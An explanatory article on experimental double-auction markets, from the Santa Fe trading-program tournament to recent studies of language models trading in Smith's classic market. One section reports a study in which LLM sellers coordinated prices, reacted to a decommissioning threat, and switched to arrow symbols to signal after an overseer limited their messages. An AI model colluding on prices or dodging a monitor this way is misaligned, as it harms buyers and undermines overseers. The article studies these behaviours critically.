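Trading alternated between two kinds of step:

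1. In a bid-offer step, all buyers could bid above the best standing bid, and all sellers could ask below the best standing ask. They did this simultaneously. The highest bid and the lowest ask then stood, with ties broken at random.
2. In a buy-sell step, only the buyer with the best bid could accept the best ask, and only the seller with the best ask could accept the best bid. If both accepted, a random draw decided which of the two prices applied.

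After a trade, both quotes disappeared and bidding started afresh. Otherwise they stayed in place for the next step.

The organisers borrowed the restriction on who could accept from a new electronic market at the Chicago Board of Trade. The restriction makes displacement harder than in Smith's classroom, where anyone could accept a standing quote. A low-value buyer who sees a low ask must first make the highest bid, which gives higher-value buyers a chance to bid more. This could raise efficiency whatever strategies the programs use, so their results are not quite comparable with those of human markets under other rules.

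Dividing time into steps also removed any advantage from fast reactions. The organisers did this to keep network delays from affecting the results.

The organizers divided $10,000 among the entrants in proportion to trading profits. A program that earned 2% of all profits would receive $200, whatever its rank. Entrants therefore had a reason to write programs that did well against many different opponents, rather than ones that took large risks to finish first.

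Entrants could practise in a market that the Institute ran over the internet every hour. They could also trade in it by hand against programs.

### How programs haggled

The manual follows three buyers and three sellers through six pairs of steps. One seller has four units, with costs of 100, 200, 300 and 400.

| Pair of steps | Best bid | Best ask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 410 | No trade |
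| 2 | 130 | 330 | No trade |
| 3 | 175 | 250 | Trade at 175 |
| 4 | 80 | 250 | No trade |
| 5 | 125 | 225 | No trade |
| 6 | 180 | 200 | Trade at 200 |

In the third pair of steps, this seller has the best ask, 250, and accepts the bid of 175, making a profit of 75 on the first unit. If the buyer had accepted the ask at the same moment and won the random draw, the price would have been 250 and the seller's profit 150.

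Accepting early avoids the risk of losing the lead to a rival in the next bid-offer step. The same seller faces this risk in the sixth pair of steps, when a rival asks 200. The seller's second unit costs 200, so it cannot undercut the rival at a profit and must wait until a trade clears the quotes.

Every improved quote also helps the other traders by moving the market closer to a deal and showing roughly what someone is willing to pay or accept. A program that makes no quotes still gets this information.

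### A winner that waited

Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared 30 programs that took part in 1990 and 1991. A simple rule of thumb significantly outperformed programs that used statistical forecasts of prices, explicit optimisation or sophisticated learning algorithms. The economist Todd Kaplan submitted the winning program, which waited while the others negotiated, then took a good deal once the gap between the best bid and the best ask had narrowed.

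The manual's example shows how this can work. Suppose nobody accepts in the sixth pair of steps, so the bid of 180 and the ask of 200 remain. A silent buyer with a value of 260 now bids 200. Unless a rival bids at least as much, the silent buyer holds the best bid and can accept the best ask. The price cannot exceed 200, so the profit is at least 60. One step earlier, the best ask was 225, and accepting it would have earned the buyer only 35. Competition among the sellers then lowered the ask to 200.

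The manual had already described "hanging behind" the leaders and jumping in just before a trade, but warned that this required a good knowledge of how others would behave. Kaplan's success suggests that a trader can get most of that knowledge from the gap between the best bid and ask.

Rust (1997), in *Dealing with the Complexity of Economic Calculations*, gives two reasons why more complex programs had so little advantage. A trading session is noisy and provides few observations, so it is very hard to work out a particular opponent's strategy. A program also has little need to know that strategy if prices quickly approach equilibrium. It can compare recent prices with its own value or cost and, if trading would be profitable, make an offer close to the last price.

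The second reason depends on the other traders, because the last price would be a poor guide if their haggling did not bring prices close to equilibrium.

### When too many programs wait

Kaplan's strategy needs other programs to make the early bids and asks. In a simple model, a market has four buyers and four sellers drawn at random from a large population. Waiting programs never make the first quote, because they need both a bid and an ask to check whether the gap is small. Haggling can start only if each side has at least one program that does not wait. If the share of waiting programs in the population is *w*, the probability of this is (1 − *w*⁴)².

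| Share of waiting programs | Chance that haggling can start |
|---|---|
| 25% | 99% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 47% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% |

In this model, waiting programs do little harm while they are a minority, but the market fails rapidly once they become common. The waiting strategy wins tournaments against a varied field, but if every trader uses it, no one trades and efficiency is zero.

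A rule to start bidding shortly before the close would prevent complete failure, but it would crowd trading into the last few steps. The Santa Fe rules allowed only one trade in each buy-sell step. If theory predicted ten trades and bidding began with five buy-sell steps left, at least half of the trades would not happen.

Later simulations that combined Kaplan's strategy with adaptive traders confirm that price convergence and efficiency depend on the proportions of each.

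Rust describes evolutionary versions of the tournament in which poor strategies quickly died out, and infers that more intelligent traders dominate the market in the long run unless poor traders keep arriving in a steady stream. But a program that waits profits from programs that haggle, so its advantage shrinks as they disappear. The surviving programs might produce a less efficient market than the original mixture. Rust notes that nobody knows whether the long-run outcomes are close to what game theory would predict, because the equilibrium strategies are too hard to compute.

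### Markets that look human without human-like traders

In the tournament that Rust, Miller and Palmer describe in *Behavior of Trading Automata in a Computerized Double Auction Market*, markets typically came close to the equilibrium price and full efficiency. Rust calls such outcomes "collectively rational" even though some of the traders are not individually rational.

A market of programs that reproduced all the regularities of human markets would be more impressive than one that was only highly efficient. Even so, none of the programs would have to trade like a person, because each pattern can arise from a mixture of programs that trade quite differently from people.

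Volatility can fall from period to period if programs keep a record of prices. Values and costs stayed the same within each round of the tournament, so a program could start a period by quoting near the previous period's prices. This would reduce volatility in the same way that memory probably does in human markets. The effect should mostly disappear at the start of a new round, when old prices become a poor guide.

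The two kinds of lost surplus can come from different kinds of program, each making only one kind of mistake. In the five-pair market, suppose that the seller with cost 66 is a program that sells quickly and displaces a lower-cost seller, and that the buyer with value 81 is a program that waits until the market closes and never trades.

A loose order of trades needs no randomness in any individual program's behaviour. Imagine a large market in which a random half of the buyers are eager and trade first, while the other half wait and trade later. Within each half, buyers trade in perfectly efficient order. Let *u* be a buyer's place in the efficient order, as a fraction between 0 and 1, and let *g* be 0 for eager buyers and 1 for waiting ones. The buyer's actual place is then

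(*u* + *g*) / 2

Eagerness is unrelated to value, so the covariance between the actual and efficient places is half the variance of *u*. Both sets of places have the same variance, which makes the rank correlation 0.5. With only four buyers, two of each type, the correlation averages 0.33.

The figure of 0.5 is close to the correlations in Lin and colleagues' classroom markets, but this doesn't mean that those students were eager or patient, because the same number can come from a best-unit-first rule, random bidding at some prices, or a mixture of strategies. A market-level statistic can rule out some theories of how people trade, but many kinds of trader can produce the same value.

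One would need to look at individual traders to tell programs from people. A buyer that stays silent during the haggling and then makes one well-timed bid is easy to recognise from its bids but much harder to recognise from the day's efficiency or average price.

### Later contests between programs

A tournament ranking also depends on who enters. Trading strategies need not have a fixed order of strength, whereas a chess player who consistently beats a second player will probably beat anyone the second player consistently beats. A program that waits may do very well against programs that haggle but badly against copies of itself, so its average profit depends on how many of each it meets.

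Later contests included traders produced by genetic programming, the method Chen and Tai used to evolve bargaining strategies. The results also depended on how success was measured. Fixed heuristics, adaptive strategies and evolved programs had different advantages when the researchers considered both average profit and its variation. In other tests by Cliff, some simple strategies beat adaptive ones, as in the Santa Fe tournament.

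These rankings show which strategies are profitable against a particular set of competitors, not how closely those strategies resemble human trading. A strategy can win by exploiting habits that its competitors share with people, such as making early offers that reveal how much they want to trade. An accurate model of human traders would then rank low. Tests like those of Anufriev and colleagues are needed to show which strategies reproduce human markets.

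### People against the tournament's programs

Some of the Santa Fe organisers soon helped to set up a market in which people could trade against the programs for money. Ed (1992), in *'token exchange' market in Arizona*, forwarded their announcement to an internet mailing list. The University of Arizona's Economic Science Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute sponsored the Arizona Token Exchange, which was due to open on 1 January 1993. Each person would trade only against programs, which the organisers would select from more than 30 strategies, including winners of the 1990 tournament and Gode and Sunder's random traders.

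The organisers wanted to see whether people could learn to exploit the programs' limitations. They planned to give people more information than traders usually get in a laboratory, including the number of buyers and sellers, the probability distribution of values, and usually which programs they were facing. People who know which programs they face don't have to infer each program's strategy from a few noisy trades, which removes part of the difficulty Rust describes.

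Pay depended on a measure of individual efficiency, the trader's profit as a percentage of what that trader would have earned if all trades had taken place at the competitive equilibrium:

payment = *a* + *b* × (individual efficiency − 100)

For example, with a fee *a* of $5 and a bonus *b* of 10 cents per percentage point, a trader with an individual efficiency of 130% would earn $8 and one with 40% would lose $1. Adjusting for equilibrium profit is useful because random values give some traders much better opportunities than others, but it fails for a trader with only extra-marginal units, whose equilibrium profit is zero.

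Unlike allocative efficiency, this measure can exceed 100%. In a fully efficient market, total profit equals total equilibrium profit, so one trader can earn more than the equilibrium amount only if others earn less, and this transfer leaves allocative efficiency unchanged.

Rust reports that the tournament's winning rule of thumb also performed well against human opponents, so its success did not come only from exploiting badly written programs.

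### Programs that earn more than people

Research on markets with several people and several programs goes back largely to an experiment that Das and colleagues at IBM published in 2001. They found that programs earned more than people in the same double auction. De Luca's *Why Robots Failed* traces the academic roots of robot trading in financial markets to this work.

In several later experiments, people also earned less than programs in most situations, even though they seemed to learn as they went. Laboratory markets may exaggerate people's disadvantage. The experimenter assigns every value and cost, so no one has to judge what a good is worth, and traders can profit only by bargaining well and reacting quickly. A program can watch every quote without getting tired or distracted.

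Speed gives programs an advantage that the Santa Fe rules had excluded. Suppose that in the five-pair market the buyer with value 93 is a person who carelessly bids 80. All five sellers could accept at a profit, but a program can accept before any human seller has finished reading the bid. The program earns more than it would at the equilibrium price, and the other sellers miss the chance to sell at 80.

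If that program is the seller with cost 66, its speed may also reduce efficiency, because it can displace the seller with cost 55, at a loss of 11 cents to the market. With slower trading, the seller with cost 55 would have had time to offer a lower price. This is one possible explanation for the result in the subtitle of *Too Fast Too Furious*, by Cartlidge, Szostek and colleagues, that faster trading agents "can give less efficient markets". The question matters in practice because major exchanges in Europe and the United States were then reporting that automated traders took part in 30% to 75% of all transactions.

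Speed can also hurt the fast trader. In *Speed Traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2020) found pitfalls for algorithms that put speed first in several kinds of market where people and programs trade together. A seller with a cost of 30 that instantly accepts a bid of 48 makes a profit of 18. If recent prices are around 70, it could have made about 40 by waiting. Kaplan's program waited until the terms were good, then acted promptly.

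De Luca found that, in markets that included people, trading agents able to work on several orders at once did better than those that could not. A mixed-market experiment therefore compares people with particular programs, and a different program could change both the size of the earnings gap and its cause.

### How the pace of offers divides the gains

Gjerstad found large differences between buyers' and sellers' performance in an experiment that mixed people with programs. Gjerstad varied how quickly the programs made bids and asks, and the pace of offers shifted income between buyers and sellers. Gjerstad concludes that traders compete just as hard at the equilibrium price as away from it, whereas textbook theory treats traders in a competitive market as passively accepting the price.

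The five-pair market has an equilibrium range of 55 to 66 cents, which is wide enough for such competition. The next table compares three days on which the four intra-marginal pairs trade. On the third day, two trades are at 56 cents and two are at 65.

| Prices | Efficiency | Smith's alpha | Buyers' profit | Sellers' profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 56 | 100% | 7.4% | 142 | 61 |
| All at 65 | 100% | 7.4% | 106 | 97 |
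| Two at 56, two at 65 | 100% | 7.4% | 124 | 79 |

Sellers earn 59% more on the second day than on the first, but efficiency is 100% on both days and alpha does not change. The order of trades can also be the same. Profit dispersion is identical too if economists measure it from the midpoint of 60.5, because each of the eight traders earns 4.5 cents more or less than they would at that price on both days, and squaring the difference removes its sign.

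The market was perfectly efficient on the third day, but the programs could still have gained at the people's expense. Suppose the programs are the buyers with values 100 and 81 and the sellers with costs 30 and 55. The program buyers each pay a human seller 56, while the program sellers each get 65 from a human buyer. The programs earn 114 cents and the people 89. If everyone had traded at 60.5, the programs would have earned 96 cents and the people 107, so the difference in prices transfers 18 cents from the people to the programs.

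Researchers can detect these differences by reporting profits as percentages of equilibrium profits, separately for buyers and sellers and for people and programs. When a market has a range of equilibrium prices, they also need to state which price they used, because the choice affects who appears to have gained. The sellers' profit on the first day was 100% of their equilibrium profit if the benchmark price is 56, but 63% if it is 65.

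## Markets of language models compared with human markets

The tournament entrants wrote programs specifically for trading. A large language model comes with no trading rule. Researchers describe the market to it in words, give it a value or cost, and ask for a bid or an ask. How closely such markets resemble human ones matters to researchers who want to use models in place of experimental subjects, and to anyone who lets a model trade for them. The usual yardstick is Smith's first test, whose 22 values and costs are easy to copy. (Researchers have also compared models with people in markets for assets that traders can resell, where, as Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Trading*, the models produced much smaller price bubbles.)

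### A first attempt with ChatGPT-4

In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, Jia and Yuan (2024) gave Smith's cards to 22 separate ChatGPT-4 sessions and ran one market for five rounds. A random number generator picked which session could post a price next. When nobody responded, all the traders got up to three final calls before the round closed.

| Round | Trades | Mean price | Reported "coefficient of convergence" |
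|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | $2.04 | 4.17 |
| 2 | 5 | $2.20 | 20.00 |
| 3 | 6 | $2.11 | 11.33 |
| 4 | 6 | $2.12 | 11.83 |
| 5 | 6 | $2.02 | 2.67 |

Jia and Yuan concluded that language models, unlike people, could not reach equilibrium. Their figures only weakly support this. The last column of their table is labelled with Smith's name for alpha, but in every round it matches the gap between the mean price and $2.00, in cents. Alpha also includes the scatter of prices around their mean, so these numbers are not comparable with Smith's.

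ChatGPT-4 did well on the comparable measures. The mean price ended about as close to equilibrium as in Smith's markets with students, and the number of trades matched the prediction in four of the five rounds. Individual prices kept fluctuating, but there was only one session, and another might have gone differently.

### Three models in Smith's first market

In September 2026, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* reported a larger replication by Pawel Struski and three colleagues in Warsaw. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, both in versions from March 2026, and a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played all 22 traders in ten separate markets of five rounds. A round worked as follows:

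1. The computer picked a trader at random from those who had not yet traded.
2. The trader saw its own value or cost, the best bid and ask, and the history of the market since the first round. It could then make one quote or pass.
3. If a buyer bid at least the best ask, a trade took place at that ask. A lower bid counted only if it beat the best bid, and the exchange rejected all others. The mirror image of this rule applied to sellers.
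4. The computer repeated these steps up to 300 times.

The instructions told traders to maximise profit, but not how to weigh a better price against the risk of failing to trade. They mentioned that a round might end when the number of orders reached a cap, but did not specify the cap.

The next two tables show average alpha and efficiency. The efficiency figures for Smith's students are calculated from the record of who traded on the last two days.

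| Alpha | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6% | 18.2% | 12.6% | 13.6% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 22.1% | 18.6% | 18.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 20.6% | 25.7% | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Smith's students | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

| Efficiency | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
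| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| Smith's students | unknown | unknown | unknown | 93% | 100% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini showed the human pattern of falling volatility and rising efficiency. Its average price also moved towards equilibrium, from $2.33 to $2.13. Gemini's prices were no steadier at the end than at the beginning, and its markets became less efficient after the first round.

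Averages over ten markets don't show whether prices varied within each market or between markets. GPT-5.4's average price in the first round was $2.00, with an alpha of 20.1%. Prices may have been scattered around $2.00 in every market, but alpha would also be 20% if half the markets traded steadily at $1.60 and the other half at $2.40.

### One-cent steps

Most improvements to the best bid or ask were one cent. An improvement that small takes the lead while giving up the least possible profit. But a rival can then beat it by another cent, and the round may end before anyone trades.

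The models differed in how large a gap between the best bid and ask they would accept to trade at once. GPT-5.4 traders usually waited until the gap was close to zero, while Gemini traders accepted gaps of about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 mini buyers accepted gaps of about 25 cents, while GPT-5.4 mini sellers mostly waited. Nearly 40% of these buyers' bid improvements were larger than 25 cents, while over 90% of the sellers' ask improvements were one cent. This difference between the roles probably helped to keep prices above equilibrium, since Smith's symmetrical schedules favour neither side.

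The first quote in a market also influenced traders on the other side, who had no obligation to respond to it. With GPT-5.4, the first trader to quote on the other side almost always quoted its exact value or cost. For example, after a seller had opened the market, a buyer with a value of $2.25 would start by bidding $2.25, which leaves no profit if a seller accepts, even though it could have bid less and raised the bid later. Smith's students instead opened with extreme quotes and conceded slowly.

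The Warsaw researchers attribute the difference between working and stalled markets to traders' willingness to accept a gap between the bid and the ask. This explanation fits GPT-5.4, which averaged only three trades per round. It does not explain why Gemini, the model most willing to accept a gap, made fewer trades than GPT-5.4 mini and had the most volatile prices by the end. Accepting wide gaps can make prices volatile. If the best bid is $1.75, the best ask is $2.25 and traders accept each equally often, alpha is 12.5% even though the quotes are centred on the equilibrium price of $2.00.

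Gemini was the only model to show its reasoning. When it was about to accept a gap, it used words such as "immediate", "secure" and "guarantee" more often, and used "strategic" and "maximize" less often. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision.

### What kind of surplus the models lost

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* does not separate the surplus lost to missed trades from the surplus lost to displacement, but the number of trades gives some information about both. In Smith's first market, the three most valuable pairs produce 80% of the maximum surplus, four produce 93% and five produce all of it. If the traders were instead drawn at random from the six intra-marginal buyers and six intra-marginal sellers, each trade would produce a sixth of the maximum on average.

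| Average over five rounds | Trades | Highest efficiency possible | Efficiency with random intra-marginal traders | Actual efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.8 | 100% | 96% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 80% | 50% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 | 95% | 71% | 70% |

GPT-5.4 lost at least 20 of its 47 percentage points because it completed too few trades. It lost most of the rest because the trades it completed were not the most valuable ones. Both GPT-5.4 and Gemini captured about as much surplus as they would have if all intra-marginal traders had been equally likely to trade. This suggests that traders with more to gain had little priority, although some of them may have traded early while extra-marginal traders lowered the average.

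GPT-5.4 mini must have lost some surplus through displacement. If only intra-marginal units trade, at most six trades are possible, and each missing trade costs at most $2.50, a third of the maximum surplus. In the first round this model made 5.5 trades on average, so missed trades alone could explain a loss of at most 17%, but the actual loss was 21%. The losses in the next three rounds were also too large for missed trades alone, and in the fifth round the average was 6.2 trades, which is impossible without extra-marginal traders. In Smith's market, extra-marginal traders made contracts only on the fourth day.

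### How fair is the comparison with people?

The human benchmark is a single group of students in the 1950s, and groups of people differ a great deal. In Smith's ten tests, alpha on the last day ranged from 0.6% to 13.2%. GPT-5.4 mini's final alpha of 11.7% is within this range, though higher than in nine of the tests, while the final figures for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are outside it. This is only a rough check because the schedules and the number of days varied across the tests.

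GPT-5.4 mini looks more human on efficiency. Its markets captured 79% of the surplus in the first round and 86 to 91% afterwards. Rough estimates for the 104 computerised markets, based on the forecasting errors reported by Asikis and Nax, were about 70% and then 85 to 88%. But the model's prices started well above equilibrium, while prices in the human markets of Ikica and colleagues typically started below it.

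The cap of 300 turns may also have prevented some trades. Six trades in 300 turns allow an average of 50 turns each. If traders improve the best quote by one cent at a time, 50 turns can close a gap of at most 50 cents, or less if some traders pass or the exchange rejects their quotes. Closing the gap between an opening bid of $1.00 and an opening ask of $3.00 could therefore take two thirds of the round. Smith kept the market open until trading stopped. Jia and Yuan copied Smith's final calls, and their older model nearly always completed six trades.

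The researchers accept that a higher cap on turns might produce more trades, but reply that slow convergence still matters because a market loses surplus until it reaches equilibrium. Human data partly support them. In the one-unit market at Simon Fraser University, people made 24 offers per round and completed 3.4 trades, while GPT-5.4 traders had 300 turns and completed 3.0. The cap was generous by human standards, so the shortage of trades came from the cap combined with unusually small price steps. Rerunning the markets with a higher cap, a final call or a minimum improvement of five cents would show how much the cap and the small steps each matter.

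### Measuring trading order from the released data

The Warsaw researchers have released their software and market data. Each trader had only one unit per round, so a rank correlation between values and trading order would avoid the bias that a best-unit-first rule creates. Fifty rounds per model would give a reasonably precise average correlation. If traders traded in random order, its standard error would be about 0.07 for GPT-5.4 mini and 0.1 for GPT-5.4, or somewhat more if rounds of the same market resemble each other.

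The lost surplus would be just as easy to divide, because Smith's first market has a single equilibrium price, so the bookkeeping formula gives only one answer. One could use the same records to check whether successive price changes are negatively correlated, as they are in human markets.

Smith's published summary is too brief to give the matching human figures, but the data from the 104 markets are public and include every bid, ask, value and cost. The most common design, used in 29 of them, sets prices in much the same way as the language-model markets. Researchers could give models the values and costs from those 29 markets. They could then compare whole distributions of outcomes, as Anufriev and colleagues did for their learning traders, instead of relying on a single human session.

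### High prices and the question of collusion

Sellers collude when they coordinate to keep prices above the competitive level. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, looked for collusion in markets with five buyers and five sellers, most of them run by GPT-4.1. Each unit was worth $100 to every buyer and cost every seller $80. In each of 30 rounds, every trader made one quote, then the computer matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price of each trade halfway between its bid and ask.

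In most conditions, sellers could send each other messages. Some sellers also received a warning that an overseer was reading their messages, a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if profit margins were low, or both. Every trade produced $20 of surplus and at most 150 trades were possible, so average prices and total profits give a rough estimate of efficiency.

| Condition | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate efficiency |
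|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 53% |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 29% |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 39% |
| Messages and threat | $96.26 | $378 | 15% |
| Messages, overseer and threat | $96.16 | $450 | 19% |

In the market that Agrawal and colleagues study, any price between $80 and $100 is a competitive equilibrium price, because five buyers want to buy and five sellers want to sell. They treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and anything higher as a possible sign of collusion. But a price of $96 is still a competitive equilibrium price, even though it gives sellers most of the gain.

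In addition to examining prices, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, rate how much each seller's private reasoning showed an intention to coordinate. The ratings were higher when sellers could send messages. Some sellers openly discussed pricing plans. After the overseer limited messages to five characters, they sent symbols such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest lower asks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers coordinated less than GPT-4.1 sellers and were more willing to compromise with buyers.

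*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* challenges the use of prices as evidence of collusion. Its traders could not exchange messages, yet GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above equilibrium for five rounds. If models that aren't colluding fail to converge, a high price cannot show that other models are colluding. One-cent price cuts cannot show it either. Agrawal and colleagues read them as a possible signal between sellers, but in the Warsaw markets one-cent steps were the normal way to post the best bid or offer.

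This objection is convincing for prices and one-cent cuts, but not for the messages, in which sellers sometimes stated their intentions. Comparing markets with and without messages also avoids the problem, because it doesn't depend on a theoretical price. But the difference in average price was less than $3, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. The threat raised prices much more, but it may have led each seller to avoid low margins by holding out for a high price, without coordinating.

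The sellers may have been trying to coordinate, but they earned less in total with messages than without, and they seem to have completed only about half as many trades. A more informative test would give sellers many more units than buyers want. In Kimbrough and Smyth's human markets of this kind, prices fell almost to the sellers' cost, which is the competitive level when there is such a surplus. If language models kept prices far above that level, they would be failing in a way that people did not, and comparing markets with and without messages would show whether coordination was the cause.

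### The same models under different rules

A model's success in one kind of market is a poor predictor of its success in another. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave four models the same values and costs under several sets of market rules. Four buyers and four sellers could each trade one unit per period for five periods. In the continuous double auction, traders arrived once per period in random order and could accept a quote, post one or pass. In the call market, everyone submitted a price and the computer matched all the prices at the same time.

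| Efficiency | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous double auction | 89% | 80% | 81% | 35% |
| Call market | 98% | 92% | 64% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was perfectly efficient in the call market and very inefficient in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction. GPT-5 was more efficient than its smaller version in both markets. The Warsaw study found the reverse for GPT-5.4. Because these findings conflict, the Warsaw study does not establish that smaller models trade more like people. Chupilkin's double auction allows only one turn per period, which makes it very different from a human one, where traders can revise their quotes until the close.

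Researchers have tested newer models only in markets less like Smith's. In *Who Should Know What?* (November 2026), Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues put ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, into a sealed double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader submitted one price and could not revise it. In one condition traders knew how everyone's values and costs ranked, and in another they knew the exact numbers.

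Most of the models were less efficient when they were given exact numbers than when they were given only rankings. Efficiency fell from 95% to 64% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7, because buyers bid less and sellers asked for more. Almost all of the losses came from missed trades. Ranking the submitted prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, but many bids were below the asks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 70% efficiency in Smith's market, reached 97% here with only the rankings and 78% with the numbers.

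People in Kimbrough and Smyth's double auctions also knew all the values and costs, yet captured about 90% or more of the surplus. But they could revise their quotes and had several days to learn, so the models may have lost more because they had only one chance to name a price. Erdogan and colleagues did not run human markets or repeat their auctions over several days, so GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear to be the most recent models with published results in Smith's market as of early December 2026.

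Reinforcement-learning traders, which improve their strategies by trial and error, lack even this comparison. Researchers usually compare them with other programs. For example, *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, September 2026) simulated a repeated double auction for electricity between households. A language model traded more energy in the early rounds than either random bidders or a simple learning program, which first had to try out different prices. The random bidders provide a baseline for performance, but only human data can show whether a reinforcement-learning trader converges at the same pace as people or loses surplus in the same ways.
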